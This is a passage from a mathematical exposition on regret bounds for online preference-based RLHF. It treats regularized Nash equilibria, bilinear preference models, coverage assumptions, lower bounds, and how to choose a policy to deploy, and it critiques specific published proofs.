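Here $\|p-q\|_1=\sum_a|p(a)-q(a)|$, which is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies with no response in common. Ordinary convexity is the case $\alpha=0$. A positive $\alpha$ guarantees some curvature between any two policies, so a policy far from the minimum has a clearly higher value. (Lee and colleagues write $1/\beta$ for $\alpha$.)

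With $K$ possible responses, some common penalties have these values:

| Penalty | $\psi(\pi)$ | $\alpha$ | Typical reason for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | $\sum_a\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{ref})$ | 1 | stays near $\pi_{ref}$ |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_a\pi\log\pi$ | 1 | keeps the policy random |
| Chi-squared divergence | $\sum_a\pi^2/\pi_{ref}-1$ | 2 | limits over-optimization of a learned model |
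| Negative Tsallis entropy of order 2 | $\sum_a\pi^2-1$ | $2/K$ | lets the policy drop responses |

The last row is a problem because the regret bounds contain $1/\alpha$. With a thousand responses, switching from the uniform policy to one that is uniform over half of them raises that row's Tsallis penalty by 0.001, while the KL divergence from uniform rises by 0.69. The Tsallis penalty therefore hardly discourages an opponent from changing its policy, and the problem is worse for language models, where the number of responses $K$ is extremely large. Tsallis entropies of order $q\le1$ avoid this problem because they have $\alpha=q$.

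Lee and colleagues also list f-divergences, which include KL and chi-squared, among the penalties they cover. This is too broad, since total variation distance is an f-divergence but isn't strongly convex.

### The generalized bilinear preference model

Suppose each response has a known list of $d$ features $\phi(x,a)$ with length at most 1, such as an embedding from a language model. In this section $d$ is the number of features, not the eluder dimension. The generalized bilinear preference model is

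$$P^*(x,a,b)=\mu\big(\phi(x,a)^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,b)\big).$$

The link function $\mu$ turns a score into a probability. It is increasing and satisfies $\mu(z)+\mu(-z)=1$, as the logistic function does. The learner must estimate the $d\times d$ matrix $\Theta$, which is skew-symmetric ($\Theta^\top=-\Theta$). Swapping $a$ and $b$ therefore flips the sign of the score, so the two win probabilities add to 1. The rank of $\Theta$ is at most $2r$, since skew-symmetric matrices have even rank.

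The three-response cycle needs only two features. Place A, B and C on a circle, 120 degrees apart:

$$\phi(A)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad \phi(B)=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.866\end{pmatrix},\quad \phi(C)=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.866\end{pmatrix},\quad \Theta=1.60\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score of $a$ against $b$ is 1.60 times the sine of the angle from $a$ to $b$. For A against B, B against C, and C against A, the angle is 120 degrees and the score is $1.60\times0.866=1.386$. The logistic function maps this score to 0.8, so the model reproduces the cycle exactly with $r=1$.

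Rank 2 is also enough for a Bradley-Terry model with rewards that are linear in the features, because adding a constant feature lets the bilinear form equal $R^*(a)-R^*(b)$. Giving every response its own feature lets the bilinear model represent any preferences with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but then $d=K$.

The linear model from the square-root section required features of each pair of responses. Lee and colleagues prefer features of single responses because a language model supplies these. Multiplying each feature of one response by each feature of the other does give pair features, but there are $d^2$ of them.

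### From strong convexity to the squared error

Their Theorem 3.1 bounds the gap by a squared error without using a formula for the best reply. Let $\pi_t$ be the equilibrium for the fitted matrix $\hat\Theta_t$, let $\pi_t^\dagger$ be its strongest opponent in the true game, and let $D=\|\pi_t-\pi_t^\dagger\|_1$. As in the square-root proof,

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)\le\hat P_t(\pi_t,\pi_t^\dagger)-P^*(\pi_t,\pi_t^\dagger).$$

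This step uses only the value 1/2 and the fact that the penalties cancel, so it works for any $\psi$.

Now write $h(a,b)=\hat P_t(a,b)-P^*(a,b)$ for the error on one pair. Skew-symmetry gives $h(b,a)=-h(a,b)$, so the average error is zero when $\pi_t$ plays against itself. Subtracting this zero leaves

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)\le\sum_b\big(\pi_t^\dagger(b)-\pi_t(b)\big)\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_t}[h(a,b)]\le D\,\max_b\big|\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_t}[h(a,b)]\big|.$$

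The bilinear model bounds the maximum. If $E_t=\Theta-\hat\Theta_t$ and the slope of $\mu$ is at most $L$, then $|h(a,b)|\le L\,|\phi(a)^\top E_t\phi(b)|\le L\,\|E_t\phi(a)\|$ for every $b$. With $W_t=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_t}\|E_t\phi(a)\|^2$, this gives $\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)\le LD\sqrt{W_t}$.

Strong convexity then bounds $D$. As a function of the opponent's policy, $J(\pi_t,\cdot)$ is a linear function plus $\psi/\eta$, so it is $\alpha/\eta$-strongly convex. Its minimum is at $\pi_t^\dagger$, and its value at $\pi_t$ is 1/2, which exceeds the minimum by exactly the gap. Therefore

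$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)\ge\frac{\alpha}{2\eta}D^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad D\le\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)}.$$

The gap is now on both sides of the inequality: $\mathrm{gap}\le L\sqrt{W_t}\sqrt{2\eta\,\mathrm{gap}/\alpha}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{\mathrm{gap}}$ and squaring, and using $D\le2$ for the alternative, gives

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)\le\min\Big\{\frac{2\eta L^2}{\alpha}\,W_t,\;\;2L\sqrt{W_t}\Big\}.$$

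The first bound leads to a logarithmic rate. The second doesn't contain $\eta$ and leads to a square-root rate.

In the published proof, Lee and colleagues first expand $\mu$ in a Taylor series and use skew-symmetry only on the first-order error, which leaves a remainder and adds $LW_t$ to the first bound. Applying skew-symmetry to the whole error, as above, makes the expansion unnecessary. Their main text also contains two slips that change only constants. It writes $D$ instead of $D^2$ in the strong-convexity step, though the appendix proves the correct version, and it uses $D\le1$ when the bound should be 2.

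For KL and the logistic link, where $L=1/4$, the first bound is $\eta W_t/8$. This is four times the $\eta W_t/32$ given by the variance formula from the earlier KL proof, because the first bound holds for a general penalty.

The argument holds for general preferences up to the step that takes the maximum over $b$. That step is difficult because the maximum includes responses the learner may never have seen. The KL proof avoids this problem by averaging over $\pi_{ref}$, which introduces a factor of $e^\eta$. Lee and colleagues avoid it with an assumption about the data.

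### The coverage assumption

They assume that the learner has an exploring policy $\rho$ whose features span the whole space. The constant $C_{min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E_\rho[\phi\phi^\top]$, so the average of $(u^\top\phi)^2$ under $\rho$ is at least $C_{min}$ for every unit vector $u$. Since features have length at most 1, $C_{min}$ can't exceed $1/d$. In the cycle, a uniform policy reaches this limit with $C_{min}=1/2$, while the 80-10-10 policy has $C_{min}=0.15$.

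If the second response comes from $\rho$, then for every first response $a$,

$$\|E_t\phi(a)\|^2\le\frac{1}{C_{min}}\,\mathbb E_{b\sim\rho}\Big[\big(\phi(a)^\top E_t\phi(b)\big)^2\Big].$$

The right side is a squared error on comparisons the algorithm makes, so we can bound it using the data. Coverage serves the same purpose here as the likelihood-ratio bound did for KL.

Lee and colleagues average the matrix over prompts as well as responses. This isn't enough, because their proof treats the two responses in a comparison as if they came from independent prompts, when both answer the same prompt. Suppose two equally common prompts have the same two possible responses, G and M. Each response has its own feature, and G always beats M. Let $\rho$ always choose G for the first prompt and M for the second. Averaging over prompts then gives $C_{min}=1/2$, the best possible value.

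Let $\pi_{ref}$ give the same answers as $\rho$ except with probability $e^{-\eta/4}$. Under KL regularization, a learner that starts with $\hat\Theta=0$ then compares G with G and M with M for about $e^{\eta/4}$ rounds, with an average gap of about 1/8 per round. At $\eta=80$ its regret reaches about 61 million, while the published bound, with constants set to 1, is about one million. The regret grows much faster than the bound as $\eta$ increases, so no choice of constants can make the bound hold in general.

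Requiring coverage separately for each prompt fixes the proof, and $C_{min}$ is defined this way from here on. This requirement is stronger because the responses to each prompt must vary in all $d$ directions.

The theorem doesn't explain where $\rho$ comes from. As practical stand-ins, Lee and colleagues suggest sampling from several language models or at several temperatures. They also give two procedures for constructing an exploring policy, though both guarantee only coverage averaged over prompts:

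- **From a list of candidates.** Given a finite list of exploring policies that contains the best one, choose the policy with the largest smallest eigenvalue on a sample of prompts. For ten features, $C_{min}=0.1$, a million candidates and $\delta=0.01$, about 69,000 prompts guarantee at least half the best coverage. This needs no annotators.
- **By direct search.** For each new prompt, choose the response whose features the earlier responses cover least. After a number of rounds of order $d^2/C_{min}^2$, up to logarithms, the mixture of these choices has coverage of order $C_{min}/d$. Each choice searches over all possible responses, which is much like what the enhancer has to do.

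### Two algorithms and their bounds

Greedy sampling works as before, except that the second response comes from $\rho$ instead of $\pi_{ref}$. The main policy is also $\rho$ in the first round. The proof bounds the sum of squared errors by applying the elliptical potential lemma to the $d^2$ products of features. This gives a factor of $d^2\log T$, and the confidence set for the $d^2$ entries of $\Theta$ gives another.

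The proof doesn't use the low rank of $\Theta$. Lee and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of the bilinear model grows like $d^2$ even at rank 2, because the values at other pairs of features may not reveal the value at a new pair. Bounds based on the eluder dimension therefore can't fully reflect the low rank.

Their second algorithm, explore-then-commit, separates learning from use:

1. For $T_0$ rounds, draw both responses from $\rho$.
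2. Fit $\Theta$ by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) that favors low rank.
3. Compute the equilibrium for the fitted matrix and play it in all remaining rounds.

After the exploring phase, the squared error of the matrix is of order $r/(C_{min}^4T_0)$. Under strong convexity the later gaps are proportional to $\eta$ times this number, so the regret is of order

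$$T_0+\frac{\eta\,r\,T}{C_{min}^4\,T_0}.$$

The sum is smallest when $T_0$ is of order $\sqrt{\eta rT}/C_{min}^2$. Without strong convexity, the gaps are proportional to the error itself, and balancing the terms in the same way gives the usual $T^{2/3}$ rate for this kind of algorithm.

The table leaves out $\alpha$, $\kappa$ (the smallest slope of the link function), and the logarithms of $d$ and $1/\delta$. For each algorithm, the smaller of its two bounds applies.

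| Algorithm and bound | General form | With the best coverage, $C_{min}=1/d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling, logarithmic | $\eta d^4(\log T)^2/C_{min}$ | $\eta d^5(\log T)^2$ |
| Greedy sampling, square-root | $d^2\sqrt{T/C_{min}}\,\log T$ | $d^{2.5}\sqrt T\,\log T$ |
| Explore-then-commit, with strong convexity | $\sqrt{\eta rT}/C_{min}^2$ | $d^2\sqrt{\eta rT}$ |
| Explore-then-commit, without it | $r^{1/3}T^{2/3}/C_{min}^{4/3}$ | $d^{4/3}r^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |

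In their ICML 2026 abstract, Lee and colleagues omit $C_{min}$ and describe the explore-then-commit bounds as free of polynomial factors in $d$. The last column shows that this is true only if $C_{min}$ is constant, which it can't be as $d$ grows.

The powers of $d$ make the bounds large even for small problems. With ten perfectly covered features, $\eta=1$ and constants set to 1, both greedy bounds exceed $T$ until $T$ reaches about 21 million rounds. At 4,096 features, the width of LLaMA3-8B's hidden layers, $d^5$ is about $10^{18}$.

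In the ten-feature example, explore-then-commit has a smaller bound than greedy sampling for the first tens of billions of rounds. But the lemma about the fitted matrix requires the exploring phase to last at least on the order of $dr\log(d/\delta)/(\kappa^2C_{min}^4)$ rounds. The theorem requires only that $T$ be this large, which is a weaker condition. With $r=1$, $\kappa=1$ and $\delta=0.01$ in the example, the prescribed exploring phase is long enough only once $T$ reaches about 7 million.

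The proof also assumes that an exploring round adds at most a constant to the regret. Under strong regularization, it can add much more. For the cycle with the 80-10-10 reference policy and $\eta=0.1$, a uniform $\rho$ has a gap of 5.1, nearly all of it from the regularization penalty. Greedy sampling mostly avoids this added regret because, after round 1, $\rho$ supplies only the second response.

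### Is the greedy bound free of an exponential in η?

Lee and colleagues say their greedy bound avoids the exponential factor $e^{O(\eta)}$ because $C_{min}$ replaces it, but Nan and colleagues write that the bound still depends exponentially on $\eta$ under KL regularization. Which description is correct depends on $\rho$.

We return to the two-response instance from the previous section, with one prompt and $\pi_{ref}(G)=e^{-\eta/4}$. We use the linear link $\mu(z)=\frac12+z$ so that G can win with probability 1. Each response has its own feature, so the coverage matrix is diagonal with entries $\rho(G)$ and $\rho(M)$, and $C_{min}$ is the probability of the rarer response.

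| Exploring policy at $\eta=40$ | $C_{min}$ | $1/C_{min}$ | Average wait for a mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{ref}$ | $e^{-\eta/4}$ | 22,000 | 11,000 rounds |
| $\pi_{ref}$ at temperature 2 | about $e^{-\eta/8}$ | 149 | about 150 rounds |
| Uniform | $1/2$ | 2 | 2 rounds |

If $\rho=\pi_{ref}$, as in the original greedy sampling algorithm, the exponential is hidden in $1/C_{min}$, and the long wait shows that it has a real effect. If $\rho$ is uniform, both $1/C_{min}$ and the wait are small at any $\eta$. Lee and colleagues are therefore right about their theorem, which takes $\rho$ as given. Nan and colleagues are right about greedy sampling when the learner has no better exploration policy than $\pi_{ref}$. Raising the temperature helps, but in the middle row $1/C_{min}$ still grows exponentially with $\eta$.

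For a language model, uniform sampling over token strings produces nonsense, so a good $\rho$ takes work to choose. Nan and colleagues avoid the coverage assumption with BENPO (Bonus-Explorer Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization), which searches for the most uncertain second response to each prompt. Under KL regularization, its regret is of order $\eta$ times the eluder dimension times $\log(NT/\delta)$.

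The proof of Theorem 3.1 extends this result to other penalties, although neither paper states this. The general part of the proof gives $\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)\le\frac{2\eta}{\alpha}\max_b\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_t}[h(a,b)^2]$. If the explorer answers each prompt with the $b$ that has the largest average squared uncertainty against $\pi_t$, its comparison is at least as uncertain as the maximum in this bound. The squared uncertainties then add up to the eluder dimension as before, and the regret is of order $\eta/\alpha$ times the eluder dimension times $\log(NT/\delta)$. This argument doesn't require bilinear preferences or a coverage assumption, but the explorer must still search over responses.

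The chi-squared penalty removes the exponential factor even when $\rho=\pi_{ref}$. This, too, is a new calculation and not a published result. If the opponent changes the probability of response $b$ by $v(b)$, the curvature of the penalty costs it $v(b)^2/(\eta\,\pi_{ref}(b))$, and it gains at most $|v(b)\Delta(b)|$, where $\Delta(b)$ is again the model's average error against $b$. The best $v(b)$ gains $\frac\eta4\pi_{ref}(b)\Delta(b)^2$, and summing over responses gives

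$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)\le\frac\eta4\,\mathbb E_{b\sim\pi_{ref}}\big[\Delta(b)^2\big]\le\frac\eta4\,S_t.$$

Here $S_t$ is the expected squared error from the KL proof, where the corresponding bound was $\frac12\eta e^\eta S_t$. The rest of that proof carries over, so greedy sampling with the chi-squared penalty has regret of order $\eta$ times the eluder dimension times $\log(NT/\delta)$.

The lower regret comes partly from an easier target. In the two-response instance at $\eta=40$, $\pi_{ref}$ has a gap of 0.0001 under the chi-squared penalty, compared with 0.25 under KL, so waiting 11,000 rounds for a mixed pair adds about 1.2 to the regret instead of 2,750. But the KL equilibrium almost always gives the better response, G, while the chi-squared equilibrium gives it only about 0.05% of the time, so a learner can have very low regret under the chi-squared penalty and still almost never give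 G.

### The numerical experiments

Lee and colleagues tested greedy sampling on random bilinear preferences with the logistic link, no prompts and a rank-2 matrix. One setting had 5 features and 20 responses, and the other had 10 features and 40 responses. They ran 10,000 rounds with 20 random seeds, with $\eta$ ranging from 0.01 to 10,000. At large $\eta$ the equilibrium was hard to compute directly, so they increased $\eta$ in stages, using each solution as the starting point for the next.

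The regret followed a logarithmic curve at $\eta=0.01$ and a square-root curve at $\eta=1{,}000$. Total regret grew in proportion to $\eta$ at first and then leveled off. This matches the shape of the two greedy bounds, but the growth with $\eta$ is weak evidence for them. Under KL regularization, even a learner that stays at $\pi_{ref}$ has regret that grows in proportion to $\eta$ when $\eta$ is small and levels off when $\eta$ is large. The change in the shape of the curves over time is better evidence, since the regret of a learner that never trains would be a straight line.

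Every run used the KL penalty, so the experiments don't test whether other regularizers give fast rates. Both $\rho$ and $\pi_{ref}$ were also uniform, so no response was rare enough for greedy sampling to get stuck.

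## Reading a bound: lower bounds, unregularized regret and uncounted responses

Every theorem so far gives an upper bound on the regularized regret of the main policy. Before relying on such a bound, it helps to know how much a better algorithm could improve on it. It also matters whether a policy with low regularized regret wins comparisons, since annotators and users judge responses without a KL penalty.

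### What no algorithm can beat

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove lower bounds for a simpler problem. The learner has K arms (actions), picks one per round and observes a noisy reward, whose mean is between 0 and 1. Regret sums the shortfall in reward minus KL penalty. For every algorithm there is an instance on which the regret is at least of order

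$$\eta K\log\frac{T}{\eta^2K}\quad\text{if }\eta\le\sqrt{T/K}, \qquad\qquad \sqrt{KT}\quad\text{if }\eta\ge\sqrt{T/K}\,\log K.$$

Between the two thresholds the bound is $\sqrt{KT}/\log K$. (The last two results need at least nine arms.) For ten arms and a million rounds, the thresholds are at $\eta=316$ and $\eta=728$:

| $\eta$ | Lower bound with the constant set to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 115 |
| 10 | 691 |
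| 100 | 2,303 |
| 728 or more | 3,162 |

In the proof for small $\eta$, the learner has tried each arm about $t/K$ times on average after $t$ rounds, so it can't reliably distinguish two mean rewards that differ by about $\sqrt{K/t}$. Under KL regularization, the shortfall is about $\eta$ times the variance of the reward error, as in the proof for greedy sampling. If the learner is wrong by $\sqrt{K/t}$ on a constant share of the arms, it loses about $\eta K/t$ in that round. Summing this loss from $t=\eta^2K$ to $T$ gives the logarithm in the bound.

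In earlier rounds the errors exceed $1/\eta$, and the loss is proportional to the error instead of its square. Those rounds add roughly another $2\eta K$ to the regret, so it doesn't vanish at $\eta=\sqrt{T/K}$, even though the logarithm in the formula is zero there.

Turning this into a proof took two new steps. First, Ji and colleagues leave half of the arms uncertain, whereas the usual hard instances for bandits differ in the reward of only one arm. Under strong regularization, every near-optimal policy gives that one arm a probability of about $1/K$, so an error of size $\Delta$ in its reward adds only $\eta\Delta^2/K$ to the regret, and the bound loses a factor of $K$. Second, they draw each uncertain reward uniformly from an interval, because the hardest reward difference, $\sqrt{K/t}$, shrinks over time while the instance has to stay fixed. For any $t$, they can divide this interval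 into pairs of points about $\sqrt{K/t}$ apart, so the same random instance is hard in every round.

The interval extends $1.39/\eta$ to either side of 1/2, so for $\eta$ below about 2.8 it extends outside $[0, 1]$, the range the theorem assumes. Truncating the interval at 0 and 1 repairs the proof and changes the logarithm to $\log(T/K)$ for small $\eta$, which does not affect the table.

Ji and colleagues also analyze KL-UCB, an optimistic algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward. Its regret is at most of order $\eta K(\log T)^2$ or $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, depending on $\eta$, so its order of growth is optimal up to logarithmic factors. But with the constants from the proofs, ten arms, a million rounds and $\eta=1$, the lower bound is about 0.001 and the upper bound is about 190,000 (for $\delta=0.01$). Even a learner that never trains has regret of at most 125,000.

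For practice, it matters more that the logarithmic rate begins only after about $\eta^2K$ rounds. A simulation by Ji and colleagues fits this. They ran KL-UCB on four arms for a million rounds, with many different reward gaps, and recorded the worst regret across the gaps. Without regularization, this worst-case regret grew like $\sqrt T$ from about round 100. With regularization, its growth slowed over time, most of all at small $\eta$. By the formula, the change should come at round 100 for $\eta=5$ and at round one million for $\eta=500$. The strongest regularization Nan and colleagues used on a language model was $\eta=400$, at which a problem with only ten responses would need 1.6 million comparisons before the faster rate began.

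### The same limits for preference games

The theorem of Ji and colleagues covers reward feedback, not comparisons. The following extension is an original calculation. Give each response a reward $r(a)$ between 0 and 1, and let

$$P^*(a,b)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

This is a valid preference function, and it makes the payoff $J(\pi,\pi')$ equal to 1/2 plus a term that depends only on $\pi$, minus the same term for $\pi'$. The gap of $\pi$ is therefore exactly its shortfall from the optimal value in a KL-regularized bandit with rewards $r/2$.

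A comparison also tells the learner no more than two noisy rewards would. Suppose each response independently earns 1 point with probability $r$ and otherwise 0. Declare the response with more points the winner, and toss a coin if they tie. The first response then wins with probability

$$r(a)\big(1-r(b)\big)+\tfrac12\Big[r(a)r(b)+\big(1-r(a)\big)\big(1-r(b)\big)\Big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),$$

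which is $P^*(a,b)$. So $t$ comparisons carry at most as much information as $2t$ rewards. The lower-bound argument uses only the number of observations and not the policy that collected them. If the rewards stay near the middle of their range, replacing the Gaussian noise of the original proof with these points changes only constants.

Both lower bounds therefore hold for preference games with K responses, even if the learner can use its second response only to explore. They contain no exponential factor in $\eta$, so they do not rule out a large improvement over greedy sampling. Ji and colleagues describe an earlier result by Zhao and colleagues that, for contextual bandits, the number of samples must also grow with $\eta\log N$.

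The known upper bounds are much higher than the lower bounds. General preferences among K responses have $K(K-1)/2$ unknown win rates, so both the eluder dimension and $\log N$ grow like $K^2\log T$, and the bound for bonus methods grows like $\eta K^4(\log T)^2$. This leaves a factor of about $K^3$ between the upper and lower bounds unexplained. The upper bounds are probably the loose ones, at least under strong regularization, because the gap then depends mainly on K numbers, the main policy's average win rates against each response.

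### Removing the penalty from the regret

Define the unregularized gap of a policy as 1/2 minus its win probability against its strongest opponent, with no penalties. For any opponent $\pi'$, the definition of $J$ gives

$$\tfrac12-P^*(\pi,\pi')=\tfrac12-J(\pi,\pi')-\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})+\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{ref})\le\mathrm{gap}(\pi)+\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{ref}).$$

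Without penalties, one of the strongest opponents always gives a single response to each prompt. If that response is $b$, the last KL divergence is $\log\frac{1}{\pi_{ref}(b)}$. Let $p_{min}$ be the smallest probability that $\pi_{ref}$ gives to any response. Summing over rounds,

$$\text{Unregularized regret}(T)\le\mathrm{Regret}(T)+\frac T\eta\log\frac1{p_{min}}.$$

The added term is linear in T, and some such term is unavoidable. Suppose there are two responses, G and M, the reference policy is uniform, and G beats M with probability $\frac12+\frac{1.28}{\eta}$. The regularized equilibrium still chooses M about 22% of the time. Its regularized gap is zero, but its unregularized gap is $0.28/\eta$. At $\eta=10$, a learner that plays this equilibrium for a million rounds has no regularized regret but 28,000 of unregularized regret, compared with the conversion's bound of 69,000.

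A learner that cares about unregularized regret can choose a large $\eta$ to shrink the added term. Bonus methods tolerate this, because their regret is at most of order $\sqrt{dT}$ at any $\eta$. Setting

$$\eta\ge\sqrt{T/d}\,\log\frac1{p_{min}}$$

makes the added term no larger than $\sqrt{dT}$, so the total stays of that order. For the ten-feature linear model with $d=230$, this is about 15,000 after a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ shows that the dependence on T can't improve in the worst case.

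The greedy bound contains $e^{3\eta}$, so $\eta$ can be at most about $\frac13\log T$ before the bound exceeds T. The added term is then at least about

$$\frac{3T}{\log T}\log\frac1{p_{min}}.$$

With ten equally likely responses and a million rounds, this comes to 500,000, or 0.5 per round. No policy can have an unregularized gap larger than 0.5. For a million candidates, $\delta=0.01$ and constants of 1, the converted bound falls below this trivial limit only after nearly 500 billion comparisons.

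Lee and colleagues make the same conversion in an appendix, starting from the greedy bound of Wu and colleagues. They prove that no choice of $\eta$ gives a bound of $T^{1-\gamma}$ for any positive $\gamma$. The rate $T/\log T$ is consistent with this, since it grows more slowly than $T$ but faster than every such power. A smaller exponent in the greedy bound would change only the constant multiplying $T/\log T$. Lee and colleagues' own version of greedy sampling reaches $\sqrt T$ regret without regularization, through its square-root bound.

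For a language model, $p_{min}$ is so small that the conversion is useless as stated. The inequality for a single opponent is more informative. At $\eta=400$, the advantage of an opponent whose KL divergence from $\pi_{ref}$ is 20 can exceed the regularized gap by at most 0.05. For a specific response with probability $e^{-100}$, the limit is 0.25. A small regularized gap therefore limits losses to opponents that resemble the reference model more tightly than losses to opponents that give very unusual answers.

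### Fast rates in games without regularization

The $\sqrt T$ lower bound doesn't rule out logarithmic regret on a fixed game, because its hard instances have reward differences of about $\sqrt{K/T}$ and so change with $T$. Faster rates are possible on a fixed game under additional conditions.

One condition is an equilibrium in which each player always takes the same action. In a preference game, this requires a response that beats or ties with every other. Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, study this case with one learner controlling both players, as in online RLHF. Their algorithm repeatedly tries pairs of actions and eliminates those it finds to be far from equilibrium. Its regret is of order $\log(T\Delta^2)/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ measures how far the other pairs are from equilibrium. With constants set to 1, this is 92 after a million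 rounds for $\Delta=0.1$ and 460 for $\Delta=0.01$. The result does not cover the three-response cycle, whose only equilibrium is mixed.

Mixed equilibria are harder because the estimated equilibrium is typically off by about $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, and an opponent who knows this can gain about that much in every round. According to *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026), Maiti and colleagues showed that playing the estimated equilibrium can produce regret of order $\sqrt T$ even on a fixed game with two actions per player. Zhang's own algorithm reduces this to $C\,(\log T)^2$ in every finite matrix game, where $C$ depends on the game. It stays near an estimated equilibrium and shifts its probabilities after observing each of the opponent's actions. If the opponent keeps favoring some actions, these shifts earn extra payoff that compensates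 for the estimation errors.

Ito and colleagues proved that a learner that sees only its own payoffs, and not its opponent's actions, cannot avoid regret of order $\sqrt T$ in the worst case, even for a known, finite set of games with two actions per player. In online RLHF, the learner sees the opponent's actions because it generates both responses.

The main obstacle to using Zhang's result is its definition of regret. Nash regret compares the learner's payoff with the value of the game. In a preference game the value is 1/2, and any policy that plays against a copy of itself earns 1/2 on average. A learner that answers A forever on both sides therefore has zero Nash regret and learns nothing. Nash regret equals the sum of unregularized gaps only if the opponent plays the strongest reply in every round. Zhang's theorem allows such an opponent, but an RLHF learner can't provide one without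 already knowing $P^*$.

### Counting both responses

Greedy sampling draws its uncounted second response from $\pi_{ref}$, which never improves. With the 80-10-10 reference policy in the cycle and $\eta=10$, counting that response would add 49,000 to the regret over a million rounds. Counting the enhancer's response would also add regret as long as the enhancer chooses responses for their uncertainty.

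Whether this matters depends on who reads the second response. A paid annotator loses little by reading a poor answer, but a user who asked a real question and must choose between two answers does lose something.

Greedy sampling has a simple variant that avoids the linear term. The derivation below is again an original calculation. Draw both responses independently from the greedy policy $\pi_t$ and change nothing else. The earlier proof still gives

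$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)\le\tfrac12\eta e^\eta S_t,$$

where $S_t$ is the expected squared error with $a$ from $\pi_t$ and $b$ from $\pi_{ref}$. The data in round $i$ now come from $\pi_i$ on both sides. By the likelihood-ratio bound, $\pi_t(a)\le e^{2\eta}\pi_i(a)$ and $\pi_{ref}(b)\le e^\eta\pi_i(b)$, so

$$S_t\le e^{3\eta}\,\mathbb E_i\big[(\hat P_t-P^*)^2\big]\qquad\text{for every } i<t.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the errors on the right add up to at most $2\log(N/\delta)$ over the past rounds. Averaging over those rounds gives

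$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)\le\frac{\eta e^{4\eta}\log(N/\delta)}{t-1}.$$

Both responses have this gap, so the regret that counts both is at most

$$\frac\eta4+2\eta e^{4\eta}(1+\log T)\log\frac N\delta.$$

For $\eta=1$, a million candidates, $\delta=0.01$ and a million rounds, this is about 30,000. A learner that always draws both responses from $\pi_{ref}$ could reach 250,000. The logarithmic section's sharper estimate of the normalizing sum would reduce $e^{4\eta}$ to $e^{3\eta}$. In the version with the eluder dimension, the factor is $\eta e^{2\eta}d$.

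The extra factor of $e^\eta$ arises because a confident greedy policy explores less than $\pi_{ref}$ does. In the earlier example of a learner that has settled on the wrong Bradley-Terry candidate, nearly one comparison in three is between A and C, but only one in fifty would be if both responses came from the greedy policy. The variant is therefore best suited to strong regularization.

### Which regret a theorem bounds

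In another appendix, Lee and colleagues classify four definitions of regret by whether they count both policies or only the main one, and whether they compare those policies with the best fixed opponent for the whole run or with the strongest opponent in each round.

| | Best fixed opponent | Strongest opponent in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies | Average-Nash | Average-Best-Response |
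| Main policy only | Max-Nash | Max-Best-Response |

The regret used here is Max-Best-Response. By the swap identity, Average-Best-Response regret equals the sum of both policies' gaps, which the variant above keeps logarithmic.

The choice of opponent can matter even more. Suppose a learner in the unregularized cycle answers A, B and C in turn, repeating every three rounds. Each of these policies has an unregularized gap of 0.3, so the regret against the strongest opponent in each round is $0.3T$. But any fixed opponent wins half of its comparisons over each set of three rounds, so the regret against the best fixed opponent is zero. A theorem about fixed opponents therefore doesn't guarantee that any individual policy is good.

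### From regret to one policy

Training usually ends with one model to deploy. If the regret is $R$ after $T$ rounds, at least one main policy has a gap of at most $R/T$, but finding it may require a validation set. Another option, which needs no validation set, is to choose a round at random before training and keep that round's policy. Its expected gap is $R/T$, and by Markov's inequality its gap is at most $2R/T$ with probability at least one half.

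The average policy

$$\bar\pi=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\pi_t$$

removes this randomness. For each fixed opponent, $\frac12-J(\pi,\pi')$ is a convex function of $\pi$, and the gap is the largest of these functions. The gap is therefore convex too, and Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathrm{gap}(\bar\pi)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathrm{gap}(\pi_t)=\frac RT.$$

Lee and colleagues prove this for any convex penalty and show that regret against the best fixed opponent is enough. In the example that cycles through A, B and C, the average policy is uniform, which is the equilibrium.

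Averaging policies is awkward for language models. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) note in *The Harder Path* that it isn't clear how to average policies represented by neural networks. Averaging the networks' weights generally gives a different policy from the average $\bar\pi$. One can sample from $\bar\pi$ exactly by storing every checkpoint, choosing one at random for each prompt and using it for the entire response. This is feasible when training makes three large updates but not when it makes a million small ones.

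Deploying the last policy is simpler, but a regret bound alone doesn't guarantee that this policy is good. A learner with total regret of 100 over a million rounds could still have a gap of 1 in the final round. The proof for greedy sampling bounds the gap in every round, including the last. For $\eta=1$, a million candidates and $\delta=0.01$, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.00037 for the last policy after a million rounds. The regret bound guarantees only 0.0055 for the average policy, because the average includes the poor early policies.

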